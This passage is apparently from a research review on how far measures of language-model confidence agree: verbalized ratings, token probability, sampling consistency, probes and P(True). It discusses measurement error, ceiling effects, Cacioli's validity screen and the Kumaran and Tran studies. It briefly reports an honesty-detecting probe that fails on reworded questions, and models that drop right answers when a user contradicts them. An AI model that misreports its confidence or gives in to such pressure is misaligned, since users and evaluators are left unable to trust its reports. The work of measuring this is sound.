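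The direction of disagreement can be an artefact too. Ghosh and colleagues first counted scores above 0.5 as high and the rest as low. Calibrated stated confidence almost never reached 0.5, so this rule labelled nearly all of it low. It produced 90 cases of low stated confidence with high sampling consistency, all from two cells, and only 9 of the reverse, which made the models appear to underclaim. When the researchers instead subtracted one score from the other, the average difference was −0.006, and neither question length nor features such as dates and numbers predicted the difference. An evaluator who uses a fixed threshold to count "underclaiming" could easily mistake the same kind of artefact for a real tendency.

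Agreement is also low for single words. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) studied two models translating from English into five languages. It measured stated confidence in each token in five ways, such as asking for a number for every word or a list of doubtful passages, and compared the results with token probability and the entropy of the next-token distribution. The average rank correlations were between −0.07 and 0.17.

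Yet the stated scores found translation errors about as well as the internal ones did, and somewhat better in the larger model. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, averaged 0.12 to 0.13 for the internal measures and 0.10 to 0.17 for the stated ones. The two estimators thus had similar predictive power but almost unrelated rankings. All the F1 scores are low, though, so both estimators could be mostly noise, with a small amount of different information in each.

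Two features of the translation study would lower agreement. A translator can often choose between good synonyms, which spreads the token probabilities even when none of the choices is doubtful. Marashian and colleagues also asked for confidence in a separate prompt and didn't tell the model that the translation was its own. The stated score was therefore closer to a review of someone else's text than to a report of the model's confidence while translating.

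Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger models might do better, though *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives one reason for caution. It asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match answers to the ages of their authors. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, but within each model confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for three others. The study didn't measure internal confidence, and guessing an author's age is an unusual task, but it shows that pooling data from different models can still create the kind of correlation that disappears on single questions.

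Stated confidence agrees less with the internal estimators than those estimators agree with one another, even after allowing for the ingredients they share. On single questions, its correlations with them are mostly below 0.2, with trivia as the main exception. Poor internal measures probably don't fully explain this, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions where stated confidence was close to chance. But a stated score that changes with the response format can't correlate strongly with anything stable, so the low correlations could come from either a noisy report of the model's confidence or a report of something else.

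## How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Weak correlations between estimators could reflect poor measurement rather than different constructs. Some errors are random, for example when an estimate depends on which ten answers a model happens to give. The correction for unreliability doesn't remove systematic errors, such as ratings stuck near 100.

### Rewording and translation

In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues compared five families of estimators on eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. The families were probes, token probabilities, sampling consistency, verbalized confidence, and the probability of "yes" when the researchers asked about a statement or question. The researchers tested how well each method ranked true statements above false ones, and questions the model would get right above those it would get wrong. (Sampling consistency applied only to the questions.)

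Probes did best overall on both tasks, and the other four methods were mostly close to chance on questions. Part of that gap came from the setup. The researchers scored a question before the model answered it by averaging the probability of the question's own tokens, which measures how predictable the wording is rather than how sure the model is of an answer. They had also trained the probes on labelled examples from the same dataset. The statement probes' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31, out of a maximum of 1, when the researchers tested them on a new dataset.

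The same study tested whether rewording changes the scores. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each statement or question, and the researchers kept those with the same meaning, about eight on average. Each method ranked the reworded items about as well as the originals. But the probe's scores for individual statements were much less stable. Many hardly changed, while others had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across paraphrases.

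Mahaut and colleagues think the probe's scores changed across paraphrases because the models had not stored some facts independently of their wording. If so, the models' confidence changed and the probe measured it correctly. Alternatively, the confidence stayed the same and the probe measured it wrongly. Researchers could test this by applying a second, independent estimator to the same paraphrases. If both scores rise and fall together, the models' confidence probably changed.

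Comparing probe scores across translations comes closer to estimating reliability. For the models with at least 40 billion parameters, scores for the same facts in English, French and Polish had rank correlations above 0.7, and for the two largest Falcon models the correlations were 0.87 to 0.92. These figures are somewhat inflated because half the statements were false. A probe that only separated true from false would produce a high correlation without measuring finer degrees of confidence.

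Changing the instructions seems to affect confidence scores less than changing the question does. Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators on 11 models with prompts that differed only in phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared scores only where the answers meant the same thing. On science questions, the standard deviation of the scores across prompts averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the estimator. They left out sampling consistency because their tests already rely on comparing repeated answers.

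A score that barely moves can still be unreliable, because reliability also depends on how much the scores differ between questions:

reliability = (spread between questions)² / ((spread between questions)² + (error)²)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between questions and 0.05 between prompts, reliability is 0.94. If both standard deviations are 0.01, reliability is only 0.5. Verbalized confidence changed by only 0.01 between prompts in this study, but this does not show that it is reliable, because the ratings of a model that outputs 95 for nearly every question would also change very little.

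### Probes that learn the wording

A probe can also learn features of the questions that are unrelated to confidence. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an extreme case. A direction in the hidden states that was meant to indicate honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like its training data. On 106 reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, even when the rewording only replaced some words with synonyms.

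In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, a correctness probe still had an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, but the paraphrases only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the original answer. The two results are compatible, since a probe can be unaffected by an opening phrase and still depend on the words of the question. The French and Polish results show that some probes generalise beyond wording, so evaluators have to test each one.

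Repeating the same question would not expose this fault. Rewording the question, or comparing the probe with a word-based classifier as Ghosh and colleagues did, is a better check.

### Scores stuck at the top of the scale

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher.

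Like the compressed scores in Zhang and colleagues' data, such ratings can correlate only weakly with anything else. If a model gives one rating to a share p of the questions and a lower one to the rest, and the other estimator's scores are spread evenly, the limit is

maximum correlation = √(3 × p × (1 − p))

For p = 0.917, the maximum is 0.48. The share of ratings at 95 or above ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the seven models, which would give maximums of 0.77 and 0.30.

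The ratings still contained some information. A question's average rating across the seven models correlated with its difficulty at 0.50, and the individual models' AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories, but the new prompt disrupted the models' answers, and accuracy dropped below 5% in five of the seven.

Larger models can have the same problem on some tasks. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated a confidence of 100 on 11 of 12 factual questions and 95 on the other. On 24 other questions, its confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 correlated at 0.55 with correctness. The samples are tiny, and because both the scale and the questions changed, the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

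### Missing replies and invented values

Some measurement errors arise when software extracts a confidence number from the model's reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. For one version, the software could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about the sentiment of film reviews. For most other versions and benchmarks, it could do so for at least 80% of that model's replies.

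Dropping unreadable replies can bias a comparison if those replies differ from the rest. In the trivia study, Cacioli found that 18.8% of right answers lacked a readable rating, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones.

Filling the gaps with a default value can be worse. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected ratings from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. Its software recorded 50 whenever it found no rating, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. The first version of the atlas presented the resulting AUROC of 0.530 as an unusual failure of the model. The corrected version uses only the 518 usable replies and reports an AUROC of 0.800, although those replies are not a random sample.

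The definition of an estimator can also change its scores. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated token-probability confidence in two ways: as the raw probability of the chosen label, and as that probability divided by the total probability of all valid labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B, which had an ECE of 0.891 by the first definition and 0.066 by the second. Two studies can therefore report different results for "token probability" on identical replies.

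The audit also found errors in the correctness labels. When a prompt asked five models to reason before answering, a program that read only the first character of each reply put their average accuracy at 14%. Extracting the final answer from the same replies raised it to 76% or 81%, depending on the method. Such errors don't change the correlation between ratings and token probabilities, but they distort every AUROC computed from the labels and would distort any probe trained on them.

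### Cacioli's validity screen

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. Someone who answers "true" to every item still gets a score, but the score reflects how they answer questions rather than their condition. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-3, a widely used personality inventory, therefore include validity scales, which clinicians check before they interpret anything else. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this idea to language models.

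In the main test, a model answers a question and then chooses to keep or withdraw its answer. The screen uses three indices:

| Index | What it measures | Threshold | Confidence interval needed for "invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 0.95 or more | Entirely above 0.90 |
| Fp | Share of right answers the model withdraws | 0.50 or more | Entirely above 0.40 |
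| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers the model withdraws | Above 0 | Entirely above 0 |

High L means the model keeps almost all its wrong answers, high Fp means it withdraws most of its right ones, and a positive RBS means it withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. If an index crosses its threshold but the interval is too wide, the verdict is "indeterminate". To be "valid", a model must also withdraw wrong answers measurably more often than right ones.

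Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, so its L is 0.958. With only 24 errors, the 95% interval extends down to 0.80, so the verdict is indeterminate. Even a model that kept every wrong answer would need at least 35 errors to fail on L, so accurate models need long tests.

Cacioli screened 20 models on 452 questions and classed 15 as valid, four as indeterminate and one as invalid. The invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its right answers. But the verdicts are not very stable. When Cacioli repeatedly screened the models on a random half of the questions, only six of the 20 got their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

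The screen can use ratings from 0 to 100 only after they are split into high and low, and the result depends heavily on the cutoff. It classified 24 of the atlas's 33 models as invalid with a cutoff of 50, because almost every rating counted as high. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, it classified 28 or 29 as valid.

A model can also pass with one question format and fail with another. Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B passed the keep-or-withdraw screen, but their 0–100 ratings had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 in the atlas and failed at cutoffs of 50 and 90. DeepSeek-R1 failed the keep-or-withdraw screen, but its ratings had an AUROC of 0.77. Across the 20 models, the AUROC of the ratings was almost uncorrelated with how well keep-or-withdraw choices tracked correctness (ρ = −0.07).

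The questions differed between the two formats, so the format may not be the only cause. But Ghosh and colleagues kept the questions the same in their three-format test and also found little agreement between formats in small models. Evaluators should therefore screen the exact format and kind of question they will use.

These figures replace earlier ones that Cacioli has withdrawn. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) reported four invalid models and described DeepSeek-R1's choices as inverted, with a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right. The November correction traced this to one set of 72 questions, of which DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71. The software had recorded the refusals as kept answers and marked them wrong.

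Cacioli also withdrew the claim that the screen had been validated by predicting how well models do when they may skip questions, because that test reused the same answers. The study in which all seven small models failed the screen used the earlier rules and cited that validation. Its raw figures on ratings of 95 or more don't depend on the rules or the validation. The revised rules still need a test on new data, since Cacioli settled them using the answers they now classify.

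The screen has a more serious limitation for honesty evaluations because, like AUROC, it compares confidence with correctness. A model that is sure of its wrong answers will fail the screen even if it reports its confidence accurately.

### The error in ten samples

Sampling consistency has a random error that researchers can calculate. If a model gives an answer with true probability p, the observed share among K independent samples has a standard error of

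standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / K)

For p = 0.8 and K = 10, this is √0.016, or about 0.13, the error mentioned earlier. On such a question, the model will give ten identical answers 11% of the time and six or fewer matching answers 12% of the time. Halving the error takes 40 samples.

The effect on reliability depends on how much the true probabilities vary between questions. The table assumes that they average 0.7.

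| Standard deviation of true probabilities | Reliability, 5 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Ten sampled answers per question are enough to separate very easy questions from very hard ones, but not to rank questions of similar difficulty. Sampling consistency is therefore less reliable in studies that control for difficulty by choosing similarly hard questions.

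Measuring consistency by the share of the most common answer also overstates it, and the error is largest when the model is most divided. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the true share is 0.5, but in ten samples the more common answer will appear 6.2 times on average, which gives an average score of 0.62.

Semantic entropy has a related bias because ten samples can miss some of the meanings a model would produce. *SENECA* (2026) notes that many entropy estimators have large errors on small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from ten samples with reference values from 100, for five models and four datasets. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average. Their mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 2.04, which corresponds to typical errors of 0.3 to 1.4 on a scale with a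 maximum of 2.3 for ten samples.

The largest errors were on biomedical questions, many of which have several correct answers. McCabe and colleagues reduced these errors by estimating how many meanings were missing from the sample, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species. In the worst case, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73, so part of the error can be avoided without more samples.

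### How far can error lower a correlation?

We also need a reliability figure for ratings, and the atlas provides one. Cacioli ran GLM-5 on the same 598 questions twice, three months apart and with the same prompt, and its ratings correlated at 0.71. Ghosh and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.13, between numerical ratings and verbal labels in small models. Using 0.13 as the reliability treats every difference between the formats as error, which is the least favourable assumption.

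Suppose that ratings and sampling consistency measure exactly the same quantity and differ only by independent random error. The correction for unreliability, run in reverse, gives the correlation that researchers should expect to see:

| Reliability of ratings | Reliability of consistency 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.2 between the two estimators is compatible with a single construct if the ratings are poor and the questions are similar. If the ratings were better and the questions more varied, the same correlation would be strong evidence that the estimators measure different things.

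When ratings are compared with token probabilities, nearly all the random error should come from the ratings. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions. Correcting for this error raises it to only 0.16 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.71, and to 0.37 if their reliability is 0.13. The true correlation could be perfect only if the ratings had a reliability of 0.02, meaning they were almost pure noise.

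Ratings stuck at the top of the scale lower the correlation further. For the most affected small models, this ceiling effect and a large random error could explain a correlation near 0.135 even if both estimators measured the same quantity. This is much less plausible for models whose ratings separate right from wrong answers well, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had an AUROC of 0.81 in the atlas. The calculation is only a guide, because the reliabilities and the correlation come from different models and questions. A proper correction would measure all of them on the same models and questions.

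### Disagreement that error can't explain

Random error should cancel out when researchers average over many questions, but some differences between estimators remain. On a difficult ten-option exam, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token-probability confidence. The gap remained when they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probabilities, and sometimes better, so a tendency to add a fixed number of points doesn't explain the results. A ceiling effect might, if stated confidence stayed high while token probabilities fell. That would be a systematic error in stated confidence rather than evidence of a second kind of confidence.

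Other disagreements would remain even without measurement error. Xia and colleagues measured sensitivity, meaning how much more an estimator's scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A probe applied only to the question necessarily had a sensitivity of zero, because its input does not include the answer. On science questions, a probe applied at the end of the answer scored 0.21, P(True) 0.18 and verbalized confidence 0.03. Repeating the measurements would not make the two probes agree about competing answers to the same question.

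The most telling disagreements occur when the same change to a conversation affects one estimator and not another. *Not One Belief* tested two pre-registered predictions about how confidence would respond when a user argued for a wrong answer, and both failed. Stated confidence, for instance, fell by 0.17 when the researchers had expected it to rise. The measures turned out to respond to different parts of the user's message. Independent random errors would not produce that pattern, but the researchers found it only after their predictions had failed and describe it as exploratory.

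## Do the estimators predict and respond to different things?

Random error can make two measures of one quantity look unrelated, but it can't make the noisier measure better at predicting something. Suppose two estimators both reflect a single internal confidence, with independent errors, and are related to an outcome only through that confidence. Then

correlation of estimator with outcome = (correlation of estimator with confidence) × (correlation of confidence with outcome)

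If two estimators measure the same confidence with independent errors, each estimator's correlation with an outcome is its correlation with confidence multiplied by confidence's correlation with that outcome. Suppose the first estimator correlates with confidence at 0.8 and the second at 0.5, and confidence correlates at 0.3 with correctness and at 0.6 with the model's choice to answer rather than abstain. The first estimator will then correlate with these outcomes at 0.24 and 0.48, and the second at 0.15 and 0.30. The first estimator's correlation is 1.6 times the second's for both outcomes, because confidence's correlation with the outcome cancels in the ratio. So if one estimator is better at predicting correctness and the other at predicting abstention, a single quantity with independent errors can't be the whole explanation.

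Interventions allow a similar test, because a message that raises a model's confidence should raise both estimators on average.

### Two predictors of one outcome

Showing that two estimators each add something to the prediction of the same outcome does not by itself show that they measure different things. An earlier experiment by Kumaran and four colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), produced this kind of result. Verbalized confidence helped to predict whether four models would abstain even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence, and the reverse was also true.

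*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) explains why this doesn't follow. In one of its simulations, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 days correlate at 0.49, but only because both rise with the temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, lowers it only to 0.33.

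Two noisy measures of one construct can both improve a prediction, because each contains information about the construct that the other lacks. If each has a reliability of 0.8 and the construct correlates with the outcome at 0.5, an ordinary regression on 300 cases will show both measures adding to the prediction more than 65% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of two constructs. A convincing test needs a second outcome, because larger samples make this mistake more likely by giving the regression more power to detect what each measure adds.

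### Kumaran's commit-or-abstain study

Kumaran used correctness and abstention as the two outcomes. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered without reasoning first. Kumaran took factual questions from SimpleQA, converting them to multiple choice with four options, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options.

In a separate prompt, each model saw its answer and rated how likely it was to be correct, once with ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and once with a number from 0 to 100. Token-probability confidence was the probability of the chosen option, computed with a temperature that Kumaran had fitted on other questions. None of these prompts mentioned abstaining. In the later prompt, the model chose whether to give its answer to a user or abstain, and was warned that some questions had no correct option.

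The models abstained on between 6% and 83% of questions, depending on the model and question set. In all eight combinations, they abstained more often when their answer was wrong, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. An estimator could therefore predict abstention well and correctness badly. The table gives AUROCs on SimpleQA. For abstention, the AUROC is the chance that an answer the model gave to the user scores higher than one it withheld.

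| | Correctness: labels | Correctness: numbers | Correctness: token probability | Abstention: labels | Abstention: numbers | Abstention: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

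For Gemma 4, token probability was better than the labels at predicting correctness, but the labels were much better at predicting abstention. Qwen3's numerical ratings show the same reversal. A single quantity with independent errors can't produce this reversal. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, since its numerical ratings only matched token probability at predicting abstention.

For each estimator, Kumaran subtracts the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for abstention. Across the eight combinations, the median gap was +0.13 for labels and +0.02 for token probability. For numbers it was +0.20, excluding one combination in which nearly every rating was 100. But token probability had sizeable gaps for Gemma 3 (+0.14) and GPT-4o (+0.10) on SimpleQA, so it doesn't always predict abstention and correctness equally well.

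The wording of the decision prompt doesn't explain the difference. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap remained larger for labels than for token probability in all eight combinations.

Token probability accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the ratings. Kumaran also fitted regressions with all three measures and divided the variation they explained into unique and shared parts. The table gives the range across the eight combinations.

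| Share of the explained variation | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to token probability | 42–87% | 0.5–24% |
| Unique to the stronger of the two ratings | 0.2–13% | 16–64% |
| Shared by two or more measures | 10–44% | 35–56% |

Token probability accounted for most of the explained variation in correctness, and the ratings added little. For abstention, the ratings usually contributed more, but much of the explained variation was shared. This overlap is unsurprising because the models abstained more often on wrong answers, so any measure related to correctness would help predict abstention.

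### Do the residuals decide between the two accounts?

Kumaran's two rival accounts of verbalized confidence can be written as sums:

Account 1: rating = truth signal + noise

Account 2: rating = truth signal + commitment component

The truth signal is higher on average for correct answers, and the commitment component is unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold, so a positive gap is consistent with both.

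To separate the two accounts, Kumaran used regression to remove from the ratings what they share with token probability, which stands in for the truth signal. Kumaran argues that under the first account, the residual is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. Under the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness. For labels, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability unrelated to the labels still predicted both outcomes, with a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

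The first account doesn't make the prediction that Kumaran attributes to it. If the model abstains whenever its rating is low, noise that lowers the rating also causes abstentions. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed, noise makes up half their variance, and the model abstains on the lower-rated half of the questions. The noise alone will then predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. This pattern was supposed to identify the second account. As written, the two accounts are mathematically the same, because each takes the truth signal and adds something unrelated to correctness.

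The accounts make different predictions only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision. Momentary noise probably affects only the rating, because these models ran at temperature 0 and didn't see their ratings when deciding. Anything that affected both must therefore be repeatable, such as a feature of the question or the answer.

One possibility is that the model repeats a misjudgement. When it sees its answer again, it might form a new, often wrong estimate of whether the answer is right, and base both its rating and its decision on that estimate. It would then have no separate commitment component, and its rating would honestly report a poor estimate. Kumaran acknowledges that a badly calibrated estimate of the probability of being right can still count as confidence.

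Researchers could test this by telling a model, before it rates its answer, that a mistake would have serious consequences. The model should then be less ready to give the answer, but its estimate of the probability that the answer is right should stay the same. Kumaran varied only the decision prompt, which came after the ratings.

The rating and the decision also share a method. Both come from a prompt that shows the model its own answer and asks for an evaluation, while token probability comes from the prompt in which the model first answered. The reasoning behind Campbell and Fiske's matrix suggests that the shared method alone would add some correlation between the rating and the decision. P(True) also uses an evaluation prompt, so comparing its gap with the gap for verbalized confidence would help show how much the prompt contributes.

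Token probability also measures the truth signal imperfectly, so some of that signal must remain in the residual, as in the heat-ratings example. But this remainder should help predict correctness as well as abstention, and the median AUROC for correctness is 0.49, which is about chance. This suggests that imperfect measurement is not the main explanation.

That median may be slightly too low, though. In several combinations the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, which Kumaran takes as strong evidence against the first account. But coarse ratings alone can cause this. When a model gives many answers the same rating, subtracting a multiple of token probability ranks those with the highest token probability last. If token probability predicts correctness well, the residual then tends to rank correct answers below incorrect ones. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme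 case, since 292 of the 296 usable ratings were 100. The residual's AUROC was 0.215, almost exactly 1 minus token probability's own AUROC of 0.79.

The regressions don't rank residuals, and in them the ratings also added little information about correctness. So verbalized confidence in these models contains something besides a noisier version of token-probability confidence, and this also influences the decision to abstain. We can't tell from the residuals whether it is commitment or misjudgement. Kumaran could predict the decision from Gemma's hidden states before the model saw the abstention prompt, but this is compatible with both.

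### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. The questions came from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set that the models answered in their own words. Kumaran gave each model its reasoning trace again when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to abstain.

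The gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08. This part of the result therefore holds well beyond the first four models.

The comparison with token probability doesn't carry over as well. Kumaran could calculate it for only seven combinations, mostly near or at the end of the reasoning trace, when the model had often settled on an answer. In four of the seven, verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. After Kumaran removed the variation related to correctness and token probability, verbalized confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. This is weak evidence for a commitment component, because if token probability measures the truth signal poorly, removing it leaves most of that signal in place.

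### Tran's dialogue study

In *Not One Belief*, Tran followed four estimators through conversations in which a user reacted to the model's answer, which didn't happen in Kumaran's experiments. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions. After the first answer, the user asked again, agreed, or contradicted the model and gave either a wrong answer or the right one. The first turn was identical in all four versions.

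Tran used four estimators: verbalized confidence, P(True), length-normalised sequence probability, and a probe trained to predict whether the model's first answers were correct. Tran applied the probe to the second answers without retraining it. The table gives the average change in each estimator from the first answer to the second.

| The user's message | Verbalized confidence | Sequence probability | Probe confidence | P(True) |
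|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Contradicts, supplies a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Contradicts, supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Tran concludes that each estimator responds to something different. Verbalized confidence falls as the conversation gets longer, and sequence probability rises when the model can repeat itself fluently. P(True) falls when the user contradicts the model with a wrong answer.

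The model's answers depended mostly on whether the user supplied an alternative. Asking again corrected none of the wrong answers, and agreeing corrected two. Telling the model it was wrong and giving the right answer corrected 65, and giving the right answer without saying the model was wrong corrected 57. When the user only said the model was wrong, 12 wrong answers became right and 71 right answers became wrong.

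When a contradiction led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so it was low for the answer the model had just adopted. Before the contradiction, P(True), sequence probability and the probe predicted correctness equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.85. After that single message, P(True) was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.86, while sequence probability fell to 0.63 and the probe to 0.65. The AUROC of verbalized confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

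The probe behaved most surprisingly on persistent errors, the 81 answers that were wrong at first and still wrong after the user asked again. Its score rose by 0.38 on average, although it was trained to give low scores to wrong answers. P(True) rose by only 0.01. Tran therefore describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps, rather than the truth.

But a model can keep an answer without being ready to stand by it. When Tran let the model abstain on the next turn, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that had stayed right. The probe's high scores on the persistent errors therefore don't indicate commitment in Kumaran's sense.

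Part of the rise came from testing the probe on the questions it was trained on. On those questions, it separated right from wrong first answers perfectly, so the scores of wrong answers started near 0 and almost any change had to be an increase. Tran later repeated the analysis with probes that were not trained on the test questions.

| Model | Change in probe confidence on persistent errors, new questions |
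|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07, not clearly different from zero |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B and Phi-4 | Negative |

With the original probes, the score rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set. On new questions, the result replicated in only two of six models. The effect seems real in Qwen2.5-7B, where probes trained on shuffled labels never produced as large a rise, but it doesn't seem to be a general property of language models.

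The estimators disagreed on other models too, but not always in the same way. The fall in verbalized confidence was specific to Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4's verbalized confidence rose after all four messages. On four other models, P(True) still barely changed when the user asked again, and sequence probability rose on three of them.

### When different responses are compatible with one construct

Tran goes too far in arguing that measures which respond to different interventions and disagree on the same conversation "cannot both estimate a single latent conversational confidence". If a patient drinks hot tea in a cold wind, a thermometer in the mouth may read higher and one on the forehead lower, while the patient's core temperature stays the same. By Tran's argument, the two thermometers couldn't both measure body temperature. But they do, since both readings will rise if the patient develops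 a fever.

The reason is that an intervention can affect a reading in two ways:

change in reading = a × (change in the quantity) + (effect of the intervention on the method)

The tea and the wind act through the second term. Because they move the readings in opposite directions, the readings can't depend only on body temperature and random error, so the second term must matter for at least one thermometer. But *a* could still be nonzero for both. Tran's results similarly count against treating the estimators as interchangeable, but they still allow for a shared confidence that each method also distorts in its own way.

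Asking a question again could well change sequence probability and the probe's scores for different reasons. By the second turn, the model's first answer is part of the text, which makes repeating it easy to predict and raises its sequence probability. Tran trained the probe only on first answers, so its scores may shift when the answer comes later in a conversation.

Comparing the other messages with asking again removes any effect common to all second turns. Relative to this baseline, a contradiction with a wrong answer lowered all four estimators: verbalized confidence by 0.07, sequence probability by 0.12, the probe by 0.18 and P(True) by 0.27. The probe and P(True) were also lower relative to the baseline on answers that were wrong both before and after the message. On these answers, the probe rose by 0.38 after asking again but by only 0.27 after the contradiction, while P(True) rose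 by 0.01 after asking again but fell by 0.17 after the contradiction. We would expect these changes if the contradiction lowered a shared confidence.

The AUROCs of the probe and sequence probability fell sharply after the contradiction. Adding the same amount to every score would have left them unchanged, so the contradiction must have changed some scores more than others. That might reflect a second kind of confidence, or just a distortion that is larger for some answers than others.

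Psychologists use state-trace analysis to test whether a single latent variable could drive two measures. The method assumes only that each measure consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the latent variable increases (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023, *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*). If one latent variable drives both measures, plotting the average of one against the average of the other across conditions should give points on a single curve that only rises or only falls.

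They reanalysed a study in which people with psychopathy did worse than healthy people at judging others' emotions but not others' beliefs. The averages were consistent with a single ability, although the pattern looks like evidence of two. The method can also reject a single variable, as in their own study of 114 older adults, where the results departed clearly from a single curve.

The four messages fall in nearly the same order on every estimator in Tran's averages. Contradicting the model with a wrong answer gives the lowest scores, and asking again and agreeing give nearly the same scores as each other. Contradicting it with the right answer falls in between, except on the probe, where it scores 0.02 higher than those two. These four conditions alone give little reason to assume more than one latent variable.

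Including the first turn changes the result, because verbalized confidence fell from the first answer to the repeated one while sequence probability rose. The two measures are positively related across the four messages but negatively related between the first turn and the second. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, call this a reversed association. They propose looking for it because the usual evidence for two processes, a variable that affects one task but not another, can also come from a single process.

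According to *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, such a pattern means either that there are at least two latent variables or that the assumption of a consistent rise or fall was wrong. But the second variable could be how easily the model repeats text already in the conversation, rather than another kind of confidence.

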